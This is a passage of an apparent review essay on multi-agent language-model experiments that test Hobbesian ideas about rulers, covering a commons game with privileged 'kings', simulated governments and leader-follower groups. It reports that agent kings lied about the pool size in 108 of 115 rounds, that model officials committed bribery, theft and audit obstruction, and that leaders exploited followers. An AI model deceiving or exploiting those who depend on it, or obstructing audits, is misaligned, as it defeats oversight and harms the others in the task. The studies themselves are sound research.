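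The results also depend on who takes part. *Security of Property as a Public Good* compares participants from Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Those from countries with more trust, or where people felt safer, were initially more likely to refrain from theft. So people bring habits from life under a government into a laboratory state of nature, much as language models bring habits from their training. Stateless societies would be more direct evidence, but Widerquist and McCall (2015) complain in *Myths about the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies* that followers of Hobbes and Locke have relied on "fanciful centuries-old stories" instead.

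### Bosses and kings

The opposing case is that authority has its own drawbacks. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) measured one of them by giving a single agent special rights over a shared resource. Four language-model agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds and can take money from it each round in steps of $3. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Every $3 taken pays the taker $1, and each agent also receives a quarter of whatever is left in the pool.

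An agent that takes $3 therefore gains 25 cents, because it receives $1 and loses 75 cents of its share in the remainder. The group as a whole loses $2. Total payoff is highest if nobody takes anything, at $1,440 over 12 rounds. (The study's own "efficiency" score is highest when the agents take $60 a round, which earns them only $960, so payoff is the better measure of welfare.)

Borah compared four conditions. Among equals, all four agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the fourth condition, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it. The agents can't talk to or punish each other, so the group of equals is ungoverned.

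The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds and the average total payoff for six of the eleven models, with five runs per cell.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100%, $1,052 | 100%, $1,083 | 100%, $953 | 60%, $640 |
| GPT-5 | 100%, $925 | 100%, $942 | 0%, $185 | 0%, $178 |
| o3 | 100%, $929 | 40%, $704 | 40%, $551 | 20%, $587 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100%, $920 | 40%, $512 | 0%, $62 | 0%, $60 |
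| GPT-4o-mini | 100%, $1,032 | 0%, $195 | 0%, $42 | 0%, $46 |
| o4-mini | 40%, $611 | 0%, $312 | 0%, $54 | 0%, $49 |

Groups of GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents did at least as well under a boss as they did as equals. Under a king, however, groups of every model except GPT-4o lost a large part of their payoff. Kings who could lie did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating the pool so that the others would take less. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names for two of the models, the results hardly changed, so the agents were probably not just acting out the roles.

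Selfishness doesn't fully explain the collapses, because they hurt the king too. Suppose three peasants take $15 each and leave $75. If the king also takes $15, the pool refills, and the king earns $20 a round, or $240 over the game. A king that takes all $75 earns $25 once and nothing afterwards. Some peasants also became greedier under a king. GPT-5's peasants took more than their sustainable share in 64 per cent of their decisions, compared with 8 per cent when all agents were equals. Distrust on both sides could have contributed.

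The human experiment that inspired the study shows that a ruler's restraint can depend on where the money came from. Borah reports that, with equivalent payoffs, human kings took an average of $18.16 from a pool that belonged to the group from the start but only $0.63 from a fund that players had paid into with their own money.

Neither the boss nor the king can protect anyone, punish anyone or limit what the others take, whereas the single lawmaker in Rehm's fishery could at least set catch limits. The experiment therefore measures how much a privileged agent harms the group but gives that agent no way to help the group as Hobbes's sovereign is supposed to.

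### Corruption in simulated governments

Real rulers govern through officials, who may abuse their positions. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had language models play government institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a court. They used three invented systems, labelled communist, socialist and federal, that divide power differently. Another model checked the transcripts for abuses such as bribery, theft of funds and obstruction of audits. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one incident serious enough to count, with 8 to 12 runs per cell.

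| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government matters more than the choice of model, unless a model is corrupt almost everywhere. The evidence comes mainly from the first two rows. The socialist system did best in both, but the worst system was different in each. The systems also differ in their economies, institutions and number of agents (21 to 28), so it's hard to say what made one safer.

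A run counts as a failure if even one of its passages is flagged, so the percentages are sensitive to false alarms. If the study's 28,112 passages were spread evenly over the 180 runs in the table, each run had about 156. A false alarm rate of one passage in 200 would then flag more than half of the completely honest runs. Human readers agreed with about four-fifths of the judge's detections, so there were some false alarms, although the judge also missed some corruption.

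The experiment has no ungoverned condition and doesn't measure welfare, so it can't show whether even the most corrupt of these governments was worse than having none.

### Rulers whose subjects can leave

Subjects who can leave may be able to deter a ruler from exploiting them. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies this with agents that can join a leader, switch to another, become leaders themselves or stay independent. An independent agent loses 1 per round. A group of m agents shares a single loss of 1, so each member loses 1/m. Each follower also loses 0.6 per round from giving up control, and the leader can exploit any follower by taking another 0.4.

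A follower whom the leader doesn't exploit gains

1 − 1/m − 0.6

per round compared with being independent. This is positive for groups of three or more. The table shows how exploitation changes the gains in a group of seven.

| | Leader's gain | Each follower's gain | Group's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader exploits nobody | 0.86 | 0.26 | 2.40 |
| Leader exploits all six | 3.26 | −0.14 | 2.40 |

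Exploitation moves income from followers to the leader without changing the total, so a researcher who measured only total welfare would miss it.

Agents can change groups after every five rounds, and exploited followers then have to leave. When a follower leaves a group of m agents, the leader's share of the shared cost rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1). In the simulations, the game has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so exploiting one follower for five rounds gains the leader about 1.96. Losing that follower for good reduces the leader's payoff by about 2.26 in a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight. The threat of departure can therefore protect followers only in groups of up to seven. Protecting them all in a population of 30 agents would take at least five leaders.

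The calculation assumes that nobody replaces a follower who leaves. In the simulations, leaders could find replacements, and the protection was much weaker. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with 30 GPT-6 Luna agents each. Five began with one leader over everybody, and five began with independent agents. At least two groups of three to seven agents existed in 117 of the 200 five-round periods. However, groups kept growing, losing exploited followers and forming again.

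After the first period, leaders exploited followers and left them worse off than they would have been without a leader in 53 per cent of the followers' rounds in runs that began with a single leader, and in 42 per cent in runs that began with independent agents. Leaders captured 104 per cent of the total gain in the single-leader runs, so followers as a whole did worse than they would have done alone. In the other runs, leaders captured 92 per cent.

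The researchers also showed the same situations to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model. Both models nearly always volunteered to lead, but Sol started new exploitation in 42 per cent of cases and Luna in 32 per cent. In cases where only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly predicted that other agents would replace those who left, while Luna's mostly mentioned the higher costs the leader would bear.

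Every simulation included leaders, and the researchers calculated the payoff of independence instead of observing an ungoverned group. Independent agents in this game can't rob or attack each other, so leaders offer a way to share costs but have no violence to prevent.

### When anarchy is cheaper

The economist Peter Leeson argued in 2007 that anarchy is efficient when a government would cost more than the wealth it would add. Suppose a group produces 100 units of wealth if a government protects property and 80 if nobody does. A government that costs 15 units leaves the group with 85, so it is worth having. If it costs 25, the group is left with 75 and would do better under anarchy. Leeson's argument covers cases where government is very expensive, as a world government might be, and cases where people have little to gain from more order, as in a small society with few opportunities for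 trade.

Hobbes could accept the arithmetic and reply that anarchy produces almost nothing, so nearly any government is worth its cost. The disagreement is therefore about how much anarchy produces and how much government costs. The table shows how far each experiment measures these two quantities.

| Experiment | Disorder a ruler could reduce | Measured cost of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Invasions | None, since the sovereign pays the agents |
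| Dai and colleagues | Robbery | None |
| Borah | Overuse, but the ruler has no power to limit it | Payoff lost when a ruler is present |
| S P and Kumaraguru | None measured | How often officials abuse power, but not the damage |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | None, since independent agents can't harm each other | Followers' loss of control, and the income leaders take |

Whether a ruler's income belongs in Leeson's cost depends on whose welfare counts. If the ruler's welfare counts as much as the subjects', money taken from them is a transfer. The group as a whole loses when taking the money destroys something, as when Borah's kings emptied the pool. None of the five experiments includes officials' wages or the cost of struggles over who rules. Oh and Smith's price of monarchy also omits them because it counts only messages.

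Ostrom's laboratory commons experiment comes closer to Leeson's comparison because it measured both the benefit and the cost of enforcement. Fines were not worthwhile by Leeson's test among players who couldn't talk to each other, because the cost of punishment used up the whole gain.
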